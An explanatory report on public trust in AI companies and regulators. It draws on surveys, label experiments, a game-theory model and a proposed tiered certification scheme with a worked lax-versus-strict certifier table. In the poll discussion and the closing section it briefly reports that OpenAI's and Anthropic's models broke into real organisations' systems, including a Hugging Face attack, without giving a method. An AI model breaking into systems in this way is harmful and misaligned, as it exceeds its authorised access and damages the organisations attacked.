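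Public trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data, cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The report also cites an Ipsos survey from that spring, which asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries about their own governments. Only 31% of Americans trusted theirs to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, while 81% of Singaporeans did.

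Yet 44% of Americans told Pew that they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" and used a different sample. The 13-point gap between the two polls therefore doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, and a trust figure means little without the wording of the question.

### What polls leave out

Polls measure how much people trust AI companies, not whether the companies deserve it, and an average can't show whether people trust the right ones. In a hypothetical market of ten AI companies, three deserve trust. In one country, 30% of people trust each company, whether or not it deserves trust. In another, everyone trusts the three good companies and nobody trusts the other seven. A pollster who averaged trust across the ten companies would report 30% in both countries, although people's trust is a perfect guide to the good companies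 in the second country and no guide at all in the first.

Quinnipiac's 74% might reflect sound judgment or plain cynicism, and one way to investigate is to ask people who know more. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of AI experts. Those experts were far more optimistic about AI itself. According to Stanford HAI, 73% expected it to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Since the experts liked the technology and still doubted the companies, the public's doubts can't all come from ignorance or dislike of AI. However, Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, and experts can share a prejudice.

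Another test is whether public opinion changes when the evidence does. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between the two polls, it became public that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems. People may not have noticed, or they may have already expected something like it. The question was also about AI's effects rather than the companies' honesty, so this is a weak test.

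The Annenberg survey has a better design for this purpose because 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer 2026, so researchers can see which individuals changed their minds. But the summer round closed on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Another round could show how much the disclosures affected people's views, especially if it included questions about companies by name.

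### Whether people tell companies and regulators apart

Public distrust seems selective. People distinguish between kinds of institution. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, about twice the share that trusted the federal government (20%) and nearly three times the share that trusted AI companies. Britons distinguish between industries. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Americans also distinguish between uses of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and 69% expected a negative effect on privacy.

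There is much less evidence that people tell one AI company from another by its conduct. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin (2026) found that 60% of AI brands were in the most distrusted quarter of the 3,000 or more brands the polling firm tracks, so some AI brands clearly do better than others. Politics may explain part of the difference. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that AI firms' standing had shifted to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic". Someone who trusts or distrusts Anthropic for political reasons has not learned whether it keeps its promises.

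Questionnaires often hide finer distinctions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked whether AI's creators put safety over profits (a question about motives) and whether they can control all versions of their AI (a question about competence). The researchers averaged the answers with a general trust question. A person who thought developers well-meaning but out of their depth could get the same score as one who thought them greedy but skilled.

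YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question put to Americans in November, doesn't specify what the leaders would be trusted to do, a fault O'Neill also found in polls about fishmongers. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), put to Britons in September, is more useful because it concerned AI companies' ability to control their models and to stop people using them to hack confidential data. Evidence could bear on either ability, but it would be better to ask about them separately, since a company might contain its own agents and still fail to stop criminals from misusing them.

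### Experiments with labels

If people want outside checks, it matters whether hearing about a check changes their trust, and whether that change depends on how good the check was. There is little evidence on this. The clearest experiments are about labels on AI products, but they are a few years old and their results conflict.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Swiss study in which Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels. The labels significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that labels increase trust. They suggested that a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and does little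 when people already trust the system or have decided not to. Research on online shops has been just as inconsistent. One team found that labels had no effect, then years later found a strong effect.

The Swiss participants judged scenarios rather than real systems, so the study can show that a label changes trust but not that the change is deserved. An experiment to test that would put the same label on good and bad systems, give some people a way to see how strict the certifier was, and check whether they trusted the strict certifier's label more. A similar experiment could compare a full audit report, a redacted one and a company's own summary. Until somebody runs such experiments on claims by frontier developers, nobody will know whether the public would react differently to METR's reviews than to a press release.

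### A model of users, developers and regulators

Theory can show what would have to be true for public trust to make AI safer. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues published a model of this in 2024, using evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whichever behaviour pays best. It has three groups:

- Users decide whether to trust an AI system enough to use it. They gain if it is safe and may lose if it isn't.
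- Developers decide whether to build safely, which costs more. They earn money when people use their systems.
- Regulators decide whether to do their job properly, which also costs them something.

Han and colleagues found that safe development and user trust appear only if regulators have a reason to regulate well. Governments can give them one by rewarding good regulators, which works to some extent if the AI is not too risky for users. Users can too, by trusting AI only where regulation is effective, as long as regulating doesn't cost too much.

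Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator gains 10 points of budget and prestige when people use the AI it oversees, and loses 3 by doing its job properly. If people use AI regardless, a lazy regulator gets 10 and a diligent one gets 7, so laziness spreads, and developers soon learn that they can cut corners. If people use AI only where the regulator is diligent, a lazy regulator gets nothing and a diligent one still gets 7. But if diligence loses a regulator 12 points, the diligent one ends up at minus 2, and laziness spreads even when people are this selective.

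In this model, undiscriminating trust and blanket distrust both do harm because they remove the reward for good regulation. The main difficulty is that the model assumes users know which regulators are effective, and most people can't tell. It also assumes that people who distrust AI don't use it. Morning Consult found that trust in the industry had softened since October 2025 while reported use kept rising. By contrast, the Annenberg surveys found that the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in spring to 21% in summer. If people keep using products they distrust, perhaps because their employer requires it, the developer loses very little from their distrust.

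Han worked on a later model, published in 2025, that adds the media. Commentators pay to investigate developers or regulators, and users follow their recommendations. Good commentary can then do some of what regulation does, but only if commentators gain enough from being accurate to cover the cost of investigating. These are mathematical results, not observations of real markets.

### Who could carry a judgment to the public

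Journalists reach the most people and have produced some of the best evidence about AI companies, such as Vox's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. They need documents, time and somebody who can read a technical report critically. Stories usually go wrong when they are shortened, because the limits of a finding are cut first, as in the coverage of Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low". Reporters can also be too even-handed. For years newspapers quoted the tobacco industry's scientists alongside independent ones, which made a settled question look open.

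Scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, give a busy reader a grade in seconds, but the grade reflects only what companies have made public. A scorecard helps most when readers can look up the individual row that matters to them.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, guards against conflicts of interest by buying the products it tests in shops like any customer and taking no advertising. That approach would suit AI products that anyone can buy, such as a homework tutor or a chatbot for children, but not models that only a company's staff can use. Consumer groups also make technical mistakes. In 2007 Consumer Reports withdrew an alarming report on infant car seats after the government found that the crash tests had simulated much higher speeds than intended. It did so within weeks, which is a good sign, but a group that can make this mistake with car seats would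 need a lot of new expertise to test AI agents.

Citizens' panels give ordinary people time to study a question. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters have spent several days questioning both sides of a ballot measure, then written a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Researchers found that voters who read the statement knew more about the measure. A panel could do the same with a developer's risk report and an outside review of it. It would need a guaranteed place to publish and a neutral organiser, because whoever picks the witnesses can steer the result. Oregon's panels have struggled to get funding. A panel also can't discover anything that the experts in front of it don't know, so it would be better at deciding how much risk is acceptable than at estimating the risk.

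### A certificate for AI systems

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certification in a July 2026 paper published by the Digital Trust Council. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, so owners of good cars have no reason to sell. Buyers of AI are in a similar position. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

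Asking companies to publish more doesn't solve this, because a developer that documents a weakness reveals it to regulators, rivals and anyone who might sue, while one that says little avoids that risk. The disclosure also earns only limited trust, because nobody has verified it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act, international standards and a technical benchmark. Most were good at checking that a company has sensible procedures. None required evidence that an AI system actually benefits the people it is meant to serve. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored well on giving buyers a recognisable sign. The paper sets five requirements for something better:

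1. The results are standardised, so that buyers can compare systems.
2. Assessors examine the system in use, over time, and not just the model before release.
3. They measure benefits as well as risks.
4. The certifier is independent of the AI industry.
5. The result is simple enough to affect what people buy.

Certificates would come in tiers, modelled on LEED, a green-building rating with four levels that a building can earn without a perfect score on everything. The entry tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, and higher tiers would need stronger proof of good outcomes. The scheme would spread through purchasing, much as SOC 2, a voluntary audit standard for how companies protect customer data, became close to compulsory after large buyers began to insist on it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that their scheme would be commercially weak if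 buyers, insurers and regulators ignored it.

They argue that certification is feasible because developers already keep test results, logs and incident records that a third party could verify. That is true, but the entry tier would then depend heavily on material the company had produced, as the lowest of the four assurance levels does. A shopper who saw the certificate would not know this. Tiers also suit some qualities better than others. A building with mediocre water use and excellent insulation may deserve a silver rating, but proof that an AI tutor improves exam results shouldn't make up for weak safeguards against it giving advice on self-harm. Partial credit makes sense only above a firm minimum on safety. A certificate for a product in use would also not cover the dangers of models that a developer runs internally.

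The Digital Trust Council also has a stake in the idea if it hopes to help run such a scheme. But the paper recognises that certifiers can be captured. It recommends public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict.

### How a label can create unearned trust

A label could make things worse than having none. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed privacy seals sold by the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't, and found that the certified ones were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it publicly claimed to carry out.

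The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose 700 of 1,000 AI products are sound, so a product picked at random has a 70% chance of being sound. A lax certifier passes 95% of sound products and 60% of unsound ones. A strict certifier passes 90% of sound products and 10% of unsound ones. If certification is voluntary, perhaps 200 of the unsound products apply but only 200 of the sound ones, because most makers of sound products already have a good reputation.

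| Who applies | Certifier | Sound products with the label | Unsound products with the label | Chance that a labelled product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sound, 200 unsound | Lax | 190 | 120 | 61% |
| 200 sound, 200 unsound | Strict | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| All 1,000 | Lax | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| All 1,000 | Strict | 630 | 30 | 95% |

With a lax certifier and voluntary applications, labelled products are worse than average, so people who trust the label do worse than people who pick at random. Strictness matters more than compulsion here, since the strict voluntary scheme beats the lax compulsory one. The public can't tell the schemes apart, because the label looks the same in all four rows.

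This objection is a reason to change how certification schemes work, not to abandon them. The certifier could publish its refusals and withdrawals, since a scheme that never refuses is probably lax. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests, as in Gujarat. The label could state one narrow claim and an expiry date, such as "refuses requests for self-harm advice, tested March 2027", instead of a word like "trustworthy". A journalist or consumer group could then try to refute that claim with evidence. As states begin to license private verifiers, they could make these practices conditions of the licence.

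### Why the public distrusts AI companies

The right remedy depends partly on what caused the distrust, and people disagree about that. Some critics say chief executives frightened the public by repeatedly warning that their products could end jobs or escape human control. Dario Amodei, the usual target of this criticism, answered it in an online post on 15 August 2026 (main passage quoted in Willison, 2026). He called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, in which people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He thought that advertising would not help and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

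Others blame what AI companies have done. Calvin's list of Anthropic's retreats and the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements are both arguments of this kind. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take a position between this view and Amodei's. They think social media companies lost public trust by rewarding attention at their users' expense, and that AI companies are repeating the pattern with chatbots built to keep people talking.

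Amodei's view has some support. In Anthropic's survey, federal, state and international bodies scored almost as badly as AI companies, as we would expect if Americans distrust powerful institutions in general. People around the world can read the same warnings from the same executives, yet trust in governments to regulate AI ranges from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Something in each country's own history must explain much of that difference, although these figures measure trust in governments, not companies. Most Americans also already lacked confidence in AI companies in 2024, well before the break-ins.

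Executives' warnings about AI seem to explain less of the public's distrust than critics suppose. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose in Gallup's polling between 2023 and 2025, when executives were already warning about catastrophe. Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's poll. But the most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss, at 64%, and Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei famously predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. Amodei and Altman have both since softened that warning while their companies prepare to go public. If such warnings were a main cause of the distrust, it should ease as the warnings fade.

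Decades of general distrust can't explain why opinion moves from year to year, or why Britons rank AI firms above gambling companies. The AI firms' conduct probably explains some of this, but no survey has yet shown that people who know more about the firms' broken promises trust them less. A researcher could test all three explanations by showing some people a chief executive's warning, others a list of broken promises, and others neither, then asking everyone the same question about trust.

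Amodei's remedy also has a weakness, because curing a disease would show that a company is competent and that its products do some good, but not that it tells the truth about its safeguards. Drug companies have cured many diseases, yet in a 2019 Gallup poll Americans rated the pharmaceutical industry the worst of 25. Even if a cure did win people over, they would be trusting Anthropic on safety because of its work in medicine. Their trust might turn out to be deserved, but a cure is not evidence about a company's safeguards.
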